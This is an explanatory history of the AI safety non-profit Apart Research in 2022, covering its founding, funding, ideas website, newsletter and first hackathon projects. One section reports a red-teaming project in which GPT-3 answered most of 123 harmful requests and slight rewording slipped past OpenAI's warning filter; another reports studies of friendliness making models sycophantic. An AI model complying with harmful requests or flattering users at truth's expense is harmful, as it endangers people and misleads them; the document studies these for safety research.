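# Apart Research in 2022: its founding, the AI Safety Ideas platform and the first Alignment Jams

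## How did Apart Research begin, and who worked on it and paid for it?

Apart Research is a non-profit that works on AI safety. Esben Kran, a Danish entrepreneur who had studied cognitive science, founded it in 2022. In its first year, Apart built AI Safety Ideas, a public website where people could post research ideas and choose ones to work on. It also ran three research hackathons, at which small teams try to get from a question to a first result over a weekend. Apart called these events Alignment Jams and later renamed them Apart Sprints. According to its *About* page, Apart has now run more than 50 of them, with over 8,700 participants.

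AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable future ones. Alignment is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of Apart's early work concerned language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text. The main public one in 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3. Most of what Apart did that year was field-building: recruiting, training and connecting people to work in a research field. The AI safety field was tiny. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from early 2023, puts OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven researchers, in a company of about 400 people.

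Newcomers to AI safety in 2022 had good reason to know people in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them rank advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems. In *There should be an AI safety project board*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn (mariushobbhahn, 2022) observed that most collaborations came about through personal networks that outsiders could not reach, such as private messages or conversations at the movement's conferences. Funding was also concentrated. The foundation Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the 2022 budget of the Long-Term Future Fund, another important funder. Writing for Apart Research in 2025, Kran still described Apart's general field-building budget as mostly dependent on those two funders and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

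### From brain-computer interfaces to AI safety

Kran describes the founding in a short biography that Apart Research hosts. He had co-founded a small game studio, decided that games would not do the good he wanted to do, and compared 14 technologies by their likely impact and by what he could contribute to each. AI safety made his shortlist, but he passed over AI because he thought it too "dual-use", meaning that the same work can serve good and harmful ends. He chose brain-computer interfaces, which let a machine respond to signals from the brain.

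That choice took him to Aarhus University, where he set up a laboratory that measured brain activity with near-infrared light. He also trained a neural network on brain recordings and adapted it to classify thoughts. So he came to AI safety with some practical machine learning experience and training in the study of minds. His background in studying minds seems to have shaped Apart's earliest research, in 2022, which Kran later described as work on the psychology of language models.

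In 2022 he went to the San Francisco Bay Area to look for work in the brain-computer industry. There he instead talked with AI safety researchers and entrepreneurs, who made him reconsider his AI timelines, or forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a language model, was also writing more than 15% of his code. He concluded that the technology would be transformative and that its safety mattered above all, and he founded Apart.

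The account is plausible, but it comes only from Kran, who wrote it afterwards and kept it brief. He does not name the people who changed his mind or explain what became of his earlier objection. The dual-use worry remained when Apart launched its website that October, and Apart listed among the risks that users might come across ideas that made AI more capable and not handle them carefully enough.

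### When and where Apart began

Kran gives no founding month. The earliest public trace of Apart appears to be a comment he left on 31 March 2022 under Hobbhahn's post, which had proposed a public board for AI safety projects two weeks earlier. Kran wrote that "we" were already working on something similar, that a spreadsheet version was nearly ready to share, and that they had started developing a web app. He gave an apartresearch.com email address. The Bay Area trip was also in 2022, so the name and the project must date from the first three months of that year.

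Apart probably spent most of its first year as a project of Kran's with a changing set of helpers, and acquired a lasting team only towards the end of that year. Kran's launch post, *AI Safety Ideas* (2022), dated 17 October, says that an early version of the website had been accessible for four months, which means it appeared around mid-June. A grant from that summer was for "the creation of an AI Safety organization", so its funder evidently regarded Apart as something still to be set up. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* quotes a mid-2025 appeal for donations in which Apart described its team as "built over 2.5 years", which would date the team's beginnings to roughly the end of 2022.

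Apart's location is less certain. Kran's laboratory was in Aarhus, and his biography also lists him as a board member of Effective Altruism Denmark, without saying since when. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* entry gives Copenhagen as the headquarters, but the wiki is an aggregator and describes the organisation as it is now. In a later forum comment about Copenhagen's effective altruists, Kran counted Apart among the ventures that Danes run, which suggests but doesn't establish that it was based there. Location may not have mattered much, since Apart's helpers talked on Discord, a chat service, and its first hackathon took place in the virtual meeting space GatherTown, with a single in-person site. By late 2025 Apart Research described itself as "remote-first", with about four full-time staff.

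It is unclear whether Apart had its own legal form in 2022. Longterm Wiki now lists it as a US non-profit through a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, but the start date of that arrangement is not documented. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts donations for a project and takes legal responsibility for them, so the project need not register as a charity. In its 2025 appeal, Apart budgeted $107,600, or 11% of the total, for this sponsorship and other indirect costs.

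### The early collaborators

Kran writes that he founded Apart, and he names no co-founder. Much of the public work was his. LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, which collects the forum's posts by and about the organisation, has twelve posts from 2022, all dated 12 September or later, and lists Kran as author of at least seven. Most of the other names come from the acknowledgements at the end of these posts, which seldom explain what anyone did.

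Jonas Hallgren has the clearest role. The announcement of the first hackathon, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* (2022), is listed on the Effective Altruism Forum under both Hallgren's and Kran's posts, and Kran thanked Hallgren again after the event. But Hallgren also had other projects and funding. In August 2022 Hallgren announced a separate course on distilling alignment research into clearer explanations. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $14,600 towards such a course in June, and in October it gave Hallgren another $10,000 to set up AI safety groups at Swedish universities. Hallgren seems to have helped Apart from outside the organisation, though this evidence doesn't rule out a more formal tie.

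Kran thanked only two people, Sabrina Zaki and Thomas Steinthal, for both the website and the first hackathon, and did not say what Steinthal did. Kran (2022) reports in *Results from the language model hackathon* that Zaki also competed in the hackathon, in a team with Luke Ring and Aleks Baskakovs. The event had 15 participants, who submitted seven projects. Kran also thanked Fazl Barez for the hackathon, without specifying a role, and Ian McKenzie, who gave the opening talk.

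The website had a longer list of helpers: Plex, Maris Sala, Michael Chen, Aqeel Ali, JJ Hepburn, Nicole Nohemi and Jamie Bernardi, along with the organisation Nonlinear. Several of them already worked on field-building. Bernardi had answered Hobbhahn's proposal in March, two weeks before Kran did, and mentioned a list of possible projects for people finishing AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Hepburn had a grant to coach people in AI safety on their health and productivity. Bernardi, Chen and Oliver Zhang, who ran a mentorship programme in alignment theory, commented on a draft of *Safety timelines* (2022), a September post in which Apart asked how long alignment would take to solve. The website's code was open source, so Apart could also invite strangers to contribute.

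None of these posts describes anyone as an employee or a volunteer, and it is unknown whether Apart paid any of its helpers in 2022. Apart produced a lot for such a loose group. By late October, besides its work on the website and the hackathons, it had released seven weekly videos summarising new safety research and was turning the series into a podcast and a newsletter (Kran, *Newsletter for Alignment Research*, 2022).

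### The grants, and the collapse of FTX

Apart's first substantial money came from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of a foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money was a regrant, meaning that it was awarded by a regrantor, an outside person to whom the fund had given a budget. The Future Fund started with 21 regrantors and typically let each spend between $250,000 and a few million dollars within about six months. It screened their choices mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal problems, and otherwise left the judgement to them. It also wanted them to find new people and projects, and said it was less likely to approve organisations that effective altruist funders already supported. Apart, which was a few months old and had a half-built website, was close to what the fund wanted. The fund did not publish its regrantors' names, so it is not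 publicly known who chose Apart.

The regrant was worth $95,000. Its stated purpose was to fund an organisation that would build a platform for sharing research ideas and educational materials, connect people working on AI safety and bring in new ones. The sum was modest by the fund's standards, as its grant list also includes $5 million for Ought, a non-profit research lab building an AI research assistant. Some copies of the list date the regrant to May 2022 and others to July. At least one copy gives 27 July for every entry, which suggests that this is the date of the list rather than of the award.

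That description does not include hackathons or the aim that Apart set out in *Safety timelines* in September, when it announced that it would "focus on measuring and reporting the progress towards safe AGI" and planned a tracker with weekly updates. The first hackathon opened eleven days later. All of this counts as field-building, but Apart was plainly still deciding what kind of organisation it was, and a loosely worded grant from a fund that favoured experiments left it free to do so.

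The hackathons started with much less money. Nonlinear gave $1,000 towards the first one's prizes, half of the $2,000 that Apart paid out. The announcement had also asked other funders to contribute, so that Apart could raise the prizes and buy more access to the largest language models. Kran did not say where the other $1,000 came from.

The Long-Term Future Fund, an obvious place for a small AI safety project to apply, seems not to have supported Apart at this stage. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, lists neither Apart nor Kran among the recipients. That isn't conclusive, since 52 of the 327 grantees asked the fund to publish nothing about their grants and many of those listed are anonymous. Kran's biography lists the fund among his supporters, but the grant from it that he mentions in his 2025 account dates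 from 2024.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the day that Apart's second hackathon, on interpretability, opened. The Future Fund's grant-making ended with the company. The hackathon went ahead and the results were online six days later, so the collapse caused no visible interruption, but it is unclear whether Apart lost money. Kran's biography includes the Future Fund among the bodies from which he "has received grants", which suggests that at least part of the $95,000 had arrived. There is no record of whether all of it did, or of whether the bankruptcy estate, which could try to recover payments that FTX had made before the filing, ever asked for it back.

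The indirect damage is clearer. With less money available for projects of this kind, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Apart had lost the funder most willing to back newcomers at the same time as other funders became more selective.

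Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Apart, totalling $130,050, for four hackathons on small alignment projects. The first grant dates from December 2022. The total comes to about $32,500 per event, many times the prize money at Apart's first hackathon, so it presumably covered organisers' time as well. (In late 2025 Apart put the cost of launching one more hackathon at around $12,500.) The grant description refers to future events, and Apart had already held two hackathons by December, so most of the money probably went on hackathons in 2023. Open Philanthropy published no reasons for the grants beyond noting that they fell within its work on risks from advanced AI.

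## What did Apart think AI safety lacked, and what did it build first?

Apart set out its first strategy in three posts in September and October 2022. It thought that AI safety researchers could not tell how much progress they were making, that newcomers had too few ways to start doing research, and that everyone struggled to keep up with new work. It proposed measuring progress, built a website for newcomers, and started a weekly news series.

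### Forecasting when alignment will be solved

*Safety timelines*, the 19 September post, begins with a gathering in London that summer. Fourteen people drew their forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a whiteboard, and their combined estimate was close to the one on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They then tried to forecast when someone would solve alignment. Very few had ever thought about it, and those who gave a date ended up at 2037, 15 years away. Apart called this "a remarkably hopeful message".

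Apart complained that people in the field kept forecasting dangerous AI but hardly ever forecast when a solution would come. To illustrate why such a forecast would be useful, it assumed that the date of a solution followed a bell curve centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of 10 years. It then drew random dates from that curve and from the Metaculus forecast for AGI, and found that the solution came first 58.7% of the time.

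Apart next averaged a collection of estimates of the chance that AGI would lead to catastrophe and got 28.7%. It then lowered that figure according to the chance that a solution would exist by a given year, assuming that a solution would work 90% of the time. In 2037, for example, the chance of a solution is 50%, so the risk falls to 28.7% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 16%.

These numbers aren't very reliable. The 2037 date came from a handful of people at one meeting, and Apart said it had chosen the curve only for illustration. The catastrophe estimates ranged from 0.00002% to 90%. They came from both well-known researchers and pseudonymous forum users, and one dated from 2008. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah complained that Apart had presented a 30% estimate for one very specific scenario as a much broader claim, for which the right number might be more like 10%. Apart also conceded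 in a footnote that many of the estimates already accounted for AI safety work, so its calculation may have counted the benefit of that work twice.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out a deeper problem, which was that Apart had drawn the two dates independently, as if knowing one would tell you nothing about the other. The discussion under the post raised several possible links between them. Better AI could help researchers solve alignment, progress on alignment could speed up AGI, and an AI takeover would make it much harder for people to finish solving alignment. Such links could change the answer considerably. If the same advances bring both dates forward, the gap between them varies less, and whichever date is earlier on average becomes more likely to come first. And if researchers can only solve alignment by studying systems that are nearly AGI, the chance of solving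 it beforehand is probably well below 59%. Apart agreed that these links mattered, said they were one reason the calculation was only an illustration, and promised more detail in a later post.

Apart mainly wanted ways to measure progress. It asked readers in a survey which indicators they would find valuable, and it sketched one of its own. A panel of 15 recognised experts would estimate how likely a proposed alignment solution was to make advanced AI good for humanity, assuming that nobody used the AI maliciously. The proposal would pass if their average confidence exceeded a threshold such as 75%, 85% or 95%. Apart also reviewed existing benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests how truthfully language models answer misleading questions. It concluded that there were too few benchmarks and that researchers used them too little.

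Another commenter suggested an easier method, which was to find past research projects that resembled alignment, look up how long they took after winning public grants, and start the forecast from there. Apart replied that its next report would do something similar with mathematics problems and solar cells. It seems to have dropped the measurement plan, as LessWrong's page of Apart's posts includes no such report and there is no sign that Apart ever released the weekly progress tracker it had announced.

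### The case for a third way in

AI Safety Ideas, which Apart opened to the public on 17 October, grew out of an April project in which Kran asked people in effective altruism and AI safety what frustrated them about the field. He hoped for more than 40 interviews and 100 survey responses, and shared the interviewing with a colleague called Jonathan. How many people took part is unknown. Kran's initial list of frustrations already contained most of what Apart would work on that year: AI safety was hard to enter, people who finished an introductory course didn't know what to do next, supervision and feedback were scarce, and it was difficult to keep up with research or to see how far the field had come.

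By October, Kran had argued in *AI Safety Ideas* that newcomers to the field lacked a way to do research that was open to everyone and took little time. They could already take a part-time course that ended in a small project, or spend three months in London or Berkeley on full-time, paid study and research in programmes such as SERI MATS. Open research would suit people who could not move because of a visa, a job, their studies or a lack of money, as well as those whom the programmes had rejected. Kran also expected it to attract more senior and active people than the courses did.

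A public list of ideas removes some of these barriers. Anyone can read it without a visa or an acceptance letter, and a beginner can find out which problems are open without knowing the right people. In *List of good AI safety project ideas*, a LessWrong user asked for a larger list of projects that nobody had taken up, because such ideas appeared only occasionally, in forum posts or towards the end of papers.

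But finding an idea is an early and fairly easy step. The beginner still has to judge whether the idea is any good, learn the methods, get unstuck and work out whether the result means anything, and an experienced researcher can help with all of that. The full-time programmes offered pay and a place among other researchers, which a list of ideas doesn't provide. Apart may have partly recognised this in April, when it proposed an ideas platform to make the field easier to enter but had no remedy for the lack of supervision.

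The plans for the website included a way for mentors to attach themselves to ideas, but the field had few mentors with time to spare, and a sign-up feature would not create more. Bounties, or payments for particular results, would have given contributors some money, but only after they had done the work, which would not have helped someone who needed an income to free up the time.

Kran pointed to online groups such as EleutherAI, which does much of its work on a public Discord server, as evidence that open, remote research could work. They are good evidence for that, but they also suggest that the third option already existed to some extent, and that it worked where people talked to one another and built things together. Apart still had to show that a website could create such a group.

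### How the site worked, and what Apart planned

At launch the site was a collection of project ideas that users could browse and add to. Users had posted some of the ideas, and Apart had taken the rest from public sources, such as posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. Apart warned that the descriptions might contain mistakes and offered to remove or reword an idea if its author asked.

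Kran wanted people to test ideas there as well as list them. Users would attach hypotheses to an idea, each specific enough for an experiment to support or undermine, and then add results to the hypotheses. These would include negative results, so that others would not unknowingly repeat a failed experiment. Funders could pay for answers to particular questions, and everyone could see which lines of research were making progress.

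Apart published a plan for the next six months. The last column of the table follows an imaginary idea through it.

| Month | What Apart planned | What could have happened to an imaginary idea |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Attract users and ideas; start an "insider" version for trying out new features | A student suggests studying whether language models go along with false assumptions in a question |
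| November | Hypotheses, with positive and negative results; email notifications | Another user adds a hypothesis: larger models do this more often than smaller ones |
| December | Ways to contact other interested users and to mentor an idea; comments that report results | Two users team up, find a mentor, test a few models and report no clear difference |
| January 2023 | Moderation, bounties and a simple karma system, which gives users points | A funder offers a bounty for a larger test; someone runs it and finds an effect, and a moderator accepts the result |
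| February | Outreach to machine learning researchers; special pages for events | The idea appears on a page for a local hackathon |
| March onwards | Editing histories, automatic checks, a more elaborate karma system, and DOIs for reviewed results | The result gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that other researchers can cite |

The later karma system, EigenKarma, would give more weight to votes from people whom other trusted users trusted. From March, Apart also planned to track the progress of whole research agendas and publish studies of what the site had produced. This was ambitious for a small group that had so far worked on the site on and off. Apart had interviewed 18 users by the launch, but interviews are better for learning what people dislike about a website than for predicting whether they will return.

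Kran listed four risks. One was that users would work through other people's agendas instead of forming their own view of the problem. Apart's answer was to give no agenda special attention, reward new and updated projects, and consult leading field-builders regularly. Another was that the site might not attract users, so Apart planned more interviews and simpler ways to give feedback. A third was that people might find ideas that made AI more capable, so Apart restricted the topics and stressed safety in its communication. Kran added that such people might otherwise work alone, and that the site could perhaps change their attitude.

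He also feared that projects mainly about capabilities would take over the bounties and mislead newcomers. To guard against this, Apart planned to vet ideas and users, and to invite administrators based on their karma on the Alignment Forum. Administrators' downvotes could hide an idea until someone had reviewed it more closely. Apart acknowledged that several of these safeguards did not exist yet.

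### The objection that the site reinforced the canon

Kran had called AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on its basic questions and methods. A self-described newcomer replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the site gave the opposite impression. The site's ideas closely followed the standard picture associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which the danger comes from a very capable general AI that pursues the wrong goal.

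The commenter worried that this would put off people with different ideas. One such idea was that quite narrow AI might cause a global catastrophe long before AGI arrives. Another was that much alignment work concerns how to fit one AI system to one user, when the harder problem may be groups of people using AI against each other.

Kran agreed. He said the site was "definitely biased towards the existing paradigm" and probably would be for its first few months. He also said it neglected a vast literature outside AI safety on the same topics. He hoped better features would make it easier to explore new directions.

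Most of the planned features seem unlikely to have done that. The bias came largely from where Apart had found its ideas, and voting and bounties would have left it in place. Choosing administrators by their Alignment Forum karma could have made it worse by letting people with standing in the field decide which ideas stayed visible. Outreach to machine learning researchers was a better answer, but Apart had scheduled it for February. Apart had known about the problem since at least April, when Kran's list included the complaint that MIRI's theories dominated the field.

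### What became of the site

There are no public figures for how many people used AI Safety Ideas, how many ideas they added or how many projects they finished. In an undated forum comment, Kran linked to idea number 75 and pointed readers to the comment below it. Ideas therefore had their own links, people could comment on them, and the site probably held dozens. Apart also used its lists of ideas at the hackathons. The launch post received 24 points and no comments on LessWrong, a lukewarm reception for a project that depended on contributors.

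It is unclear how much of the roadmap Apart completed. *Explore the AI Safety Ideas Platform*, an undated listing on an effective altruism website, describes the site as a tool for collecting research, collaborating on projects and facilitating mentorship, which shows what Apart intended but not whether anyone found a mentor there. There is no public evidence that anyone claimed a bounty or that any result received a DOI.

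It is also not known when development ended. The October announcement is the only post about the site on LessWrong's page for Apart, while posts about hackathons and their results continued to appear. The most likely explanation is that Apart shifted its effort from the site to the hackathons over the following months.

A later project ran into the same difficulties. *AI-Plans.com* announced a website where people could post and criticise plans for alignment. When its developers considered whether someone had already done this, one remembered hearing of a site with a name like "AI ideas", which had not been working when that developer last checked. This may have been Apart's site, but the recollection is too vague to be sure.

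The advice that readers gave the developers of AI-Plans applies well to AI Safety Ideas. A commenter named Ruby warned that the hard part would be getting the right people to contribute and then come back. Voting works only if the voters have good judgement, so a site needs good users before its rankings are much use. Ruby recommended building very little at first, and suggested LessWrong's wiki as an alternative, since LessWrong already had karma, spam protection and many readers interested in alignment. Apart's plan, by contrast, called for two karma systems within six months. The developers of AI-Plans later reported more than 40 submissions to an event where people criticised alignment plans together.

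Apart also came to rely on events. In a later appeal for funding, it describes a three-part model of weekend research sprints, a four-week programme that develops the best ideas from them, and a fellowship of three to six months with computing resources, project management and mentorship. The model does not include the ideas website, but it provides much of what a list of ideas lacked.

### The weekly updates

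The news series had a more modest aim than the measurement plan and lasted longer. Apart announced it in September as a set of YouTube videos called the Safe AI Progress Report, and had renamed it the ML (machine learning) Safety Updates by October. Each video ran four to six minutes. The podcast and newsletter followed in the week of 20 October.

Apart argued that alignment research had grown and that no newsletter covered it weekly. The best-known one, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, had started as a weekly in April 2018 but had published only three issues so far in 2022. Others came out monthly or focused on particular topics. Apart also wanted to include work that rarely reached effective altruism forums, on subjects such as cybersecurity, AI legislation and robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs). Apart's own overview of the alternatives did include a roughly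 weekly review of alignment papers, so the gap was a little narrower than this suggests.

The edition of 20 October, for example, led with an essay by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, against the usual arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, followed by a reply from Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein. It then covered a forum writer's argument that AGI would arrive within 20 years, and ended with opportunities such as a research fellowship whose applications closed that Sunday. Opening with the case against the field's central worry was a fair-minded choice for a series meant to bring people into the field.

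Apart recognised that a weekly schedule might lead it to misrepresent someone's research, and it invited corrections to its scripts. It also noted that if it ended the series, others might be discouraged from starting a new one because this one had existed. It promised to announce publicly if it stopped and to ask others to take over.

The series stopped, probably in the spring of 2023. Apart posted six weekly updates on LessWrong between 2 December and 20 January, with a break over Christmas, and none scored above 19 points. The newsletter continued for a few more months. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists 31 issues. One of the last is a summary of hackathon results that Apart also posted on LessWrong on 13 April. It was followed by *Apart Newsletter #27*, which covers new work on how language models learn, and a final issue on whether language models can ever be fully aligned.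 The newsletter therefore probably ended in late April or May, about half a year after it began. It is not known when the videos and the podcast stopped.

There is no known farewell or call for a successor of the kind Apart had promised. Its fear of deterring other people seems to have been unfounded, though, because issue 27 introduced readers to several new AI safety newsletters.

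## How did the first Alignment Jam work, and what did it find?

Apart's first hackathon opened on Friday 30 September 2022. Its subject was black-box investigation, which means studying a model only through its inputs and outputs, as a psychologist studies behaviour. *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, a later funding request from Apart, dates the Alignment Jams from November 2022, the month of the second hackathon. But the September announcement, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, had already called the first event an Alignment Jam. Apart may have come to regard that event as a trial run, or may have got the date wrong.

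The event also tested the hackathon format itself. Apart wanted to know whether hackathons could produce real research results and ideas, give participants research experience, and scale up as an attractive way into the alignment community. (Another version of the announcement has research "confidence" instead of experience.) If the event went well, Apart planned to repeat the format with other research topics.

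### Why Apart chose black-box research

The idea came from *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. People sometimes describe interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as neuroscience for AI. Shlegeris thought more people should do the equivalent of psychology and try to work out how language models function by watching what they do. He expected this to suit analytical people who love thinking about language but don't love mathematics or computer science.

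When a reader asked why Apart had picked this topic, Kran replied that it gave qualitative results very quickly and that everyone could relate to it. Most people could contribute something meaningful because the subject was language. Participants could also draw on good recent projects and on the many methods already worked out in cognitive psychology, a much older field.

These are mostly reasons the topic would suit a weekend with beginners, and they don't show that it was the most useful topic for AI safety. Shlegeris had also imagined a much longer commitment, and wrote that he would probably fund people to spend at least a few months on the topic.

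### How the weekend ran

Participants signed up on itch.io, a website where independent developers publish games and hold "game jams", which are short contests to make a game. Kran had been a member since 2016, and the name "Alignment Jam" probably comes from these contests. Participants met in GatherTown or at the physical site, and did not need to know how to code.

It began at 6 p.m. Central European time with an hour for introductions, forming teams and a talk by Ian McKenzie. McKenzie was an organiser of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The event lasted 44 hours, so it would have ended at about 2 p.m. on Sunday.

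Apart gave the teams starter code, data sources and credits for sending prompts to OpenAI's models automatically. Teams could also type prompts into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, or use a model from EleutherAI. AI Safety Ideas listed possible projects. Each team had to submit a report, a notebook or code, and give a presentation of less than five minutes.

At nine on Friday evening, Kran posted that two teams, of three and five people, were working at the physical site, mostly getting a feel for GPT-3 in the Playground. Participants spent an average of 17 hours on their projects. A couple joined on Saturday and put in only a few hours, and one person won a prize while also attending an effective altruism retreat. If the average covers everyone, each project took about 36 hours of work in total.

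Turnout was lower than Apart had hoped. Three hours before the start, Kran still expected 30 to 35 people. In the end, 29 people signed up and 15 took part, even though Apart had asked people to sign up only if they expected to come. The $2,000 in prizes went to four of the seven projects.

Kran said afterwards that attendance of about half the sign-ups seemed normal, so he advised making the virtual space smaller than the expected numbers would need. He had removed half the chairs in GatherTown just before the opening talks, which made it feel much more personal. He also thought the organisers should have visited groups in the virtual space more often to ask whether they had problems.

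Other difficulties were technical. McKenzie's talk was shown both at the physical site and in GatherTown, which made it impossible to record for people who joined later. GatherTown also worked poorly for questions and answers. For the next hackathon, Apart moved the talk, the help desk and the search for teammates to Discord. It kept the starter code, which Kran highly recommended, and planned to expand it.

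### How the judges scored projects

The judges were to score each project from 1 to 10 on five criteria, with alignment counting double. Apart did not explain how to combine the scores, but a weighted average is the natural reading. The last two columns show this calculation for an invented project.

| Criterion | Weight | What the judges considered | Invented score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
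| Alignment | 2 | How well the result informs the long-term alignment of large language models | 8 | 16 |
| AI psychology | 1 | Whether it could guide future work of this kind | 5 | 5 |
| Novelty | 1 | Whether the result is new and surprising | 6 | 6 |
| Generality | 1 | Whether the team tested its hypothesis on more than one or two prompts | 4 | 4 |
| Reproducibility | 1 | Whether others could easily repeat the work and get the same result | 7 | 7 |
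| Total | 6 | | | 38 |

The project gets 38/6, or about 6.3. With equal weights it would get 6.0, so the extra weight on alignment changes the result little unless a project's alignment score is far from its other scores. For generality, Apart suggested that a top score might require a statistical test on more than 200 prompts. That was a high standard for a weekend but a sensible one, since a small change in wording can alter a model's answer.

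Kran posted the judges' comments on all seven projects, but no scores. The comments were warm but not always careful. Kran's later summary covers only five of the projects. One of the two omitted projects seems to have replicated a paper on prompting models to do mathematics, and the other compared a model's answers with people's. The judges wrote "Not too much" and "Probably nothing major" about what these two contributed to alignment.

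### Friendliness and truthfulness

The first-prize project, *Internal Conflict in GPT-3* by Zaki, Ring and Baskakovs, has held up best. It tested whether instructions to be friendly make a model less truthful. One version of the instructions told GPT-3 that it was always truthful and always corrected false statements. The other versions added that it was "very agreeable" or "very friendly". The team then gave it plainly false claims, such as that eggs are vegan, surrounded by varying amounts of cheerful small talk.

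GPT-3 was more truthful when the instructions mentioned only truthfulness. The judges put the difference at "quite a few" percentage points, but Kran's summary gives no figures. "Agreeable" is an awkward word to test because it can mean inclined to agree, and a model that agrees with a false claim is following that instruction. The "friendly" version is better evidence. Another version with an unrelated trait, such as "very concise", would have shown whether any extra instruction distracts the model from correcting mistakes.

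Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provided much stronger evidence in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models on chatbot responses rewritten to sound warmer with the same content. The warm models' error rate averaged 7.43 percentage points higher on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when users also stated a false belief.

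Ibrahim and colleagues ran a kind of control that teams rarely have time for in a weekend project. They trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same responses, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. So the extra errors probably came from the warmth, not the additional training.

They also instructed three models to be warm, without training them to be. This is much closer to what the hackathon team did. The effect was weaker and varied between models and tasks, although one model's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. The hackathon team was therefore probably right that friendliness can make a model less truthful, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and how it is made friendly.

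### Harmful requests

Samuel Vinter, Ingrid Sofia Mikaela Backman, Glorija Stvol and Nina Thornton took second prize with *AI: My Partner in Crime*. They red teamed text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, meaning they deliberately tried to make it misbehave. They sent it 123 harmful requests and labeled each response by hand on eight yes-or-no questions.

They rated 122 of the responses as helpful in answering the request, 113 as specific and 115 as dangerous. The Playground warned that a response broke OpenAI's guidelines in only 22 cases, or 18%, so at least 93 dangerous responses received no warning. The warnings also seemed to depend on particular combinations of words, so slightly rewording a request could avoid them.

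This was good evidence that the filter missed a lot then. But 18% is not a general detection rate, because the team wrote the requests to get bad responses and did not vary them systematically. All of the requests were harmful, so the test also could not measure how often the filter flagged harmless ones. That matters because a filter can catch more harmful requests simply by flagging more of everything.

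### Nonsense syllogisms and leading questions

Lucas Jun Koba Sato won third prize for giving a language model a psychological test of 30 nonsense syllogisms. In one, the premises are that all trees are fish and all fish are horses. It follows that all trees are horses, but not that all horses are trees. Because the statements are absurd, the model cannot rely on facts about trees and horses and has to judge whether the conclusion follows.

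Sato tried adding worked examples, giving hints about the task and replacing the nouns with invented words, but the model never did well. It tended to call the reasoning poor when given hints and good when given examples. These shifts suggest that the prompt's format influenced the answers more than the logic did.

However, the test had only 30 items. Someone who guessed on every item would usually get between 10 and 20 right, so the test can't distinguish a weak ability from none. Kran's summary presented the experiment as showing how well language models ground their symbols, or connect words to what the words stand for. That overstates the result, because a logic test with meaningless premises reveals little about whether a model connects the word "tree" to trees.

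Laura Paulsen's project, which won no prize, tested leading questions. She asked a model either "It is okay to do this, isn't it?" or "It is not okay to do this, is it?", filling in ethical and unethical actions. She ran the questions with and without a standard set of example questions and answers from the Playground. The eight combinations let her compare the effects of the wording, the type of action and the examples.

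The framing greatly changed how often the model approved of an action. The Playground examples produced more answers that were neither yes nor no, probably because the examples contained detailed answers. The judges found the framing effect unsurprising but liked the design. One weakness of the design is that "yes" is an ambiguous reply to "It is not okay, is it?", so the result depends partly on how Paulsen labelled such replies.

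### Hindsight neglect and "Let's think step by step"

The fourth prize went to Victor Levoso, Richard Annilo, Theresa Thoraldson and Chris Lons, who worked on a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize called hindsight neglect. It tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds and not by how it happened to turn out. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, give the example of David, who has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The expected value, or average result if he played many times, is:

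0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

David plays and wins $5. The model's task is to judge whether he made the right decision, and the correct answer is no, because he took a terrible bet and got lucky.

The difficulty comes from ten solved examples that precede the question. Their answers are all correct, but every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. A model could therefore get all ten right by looking only at whether the person won, which gives the wrong answer for David. McKenzie and colleagues found that smaller models answered roughly at random, while larger ones could pick up the misleading pattern and did worse than chance.

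The hackathon team reproduced this trend and then added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The model's accuracy on the bets rose from 35% to 81%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The team also went through the model's written reasoning case by case to see where the calculations went wrong. The judges wrote that they had not seen the prompt before, but Kran acknowledged in his summary that other researchers had already introduced it.

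A commenter on LessWrong called it a cool demonstration but wanted to see two more experiments before finding it surprising. The ten examples all go straight from the question to a one-letter answer. The added sentence breaks that pattern, and the break alone might stop the model from copying the examples. The commenter asked whether the sentence would still help if it appeared in every example, and whether a random string of text would work just as well.

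The random string is a better control than adding the sentence to every example. If a bare letter still followed the sentence each time, the model might learn to skip the reasoning, and the benefit could disappear. A random string would interrupt the pattern without prompting any reasoning. Still, the interruption alone can't easily explain the 81%, unless GPT-3 could already judge such bets well when nothing misled it.

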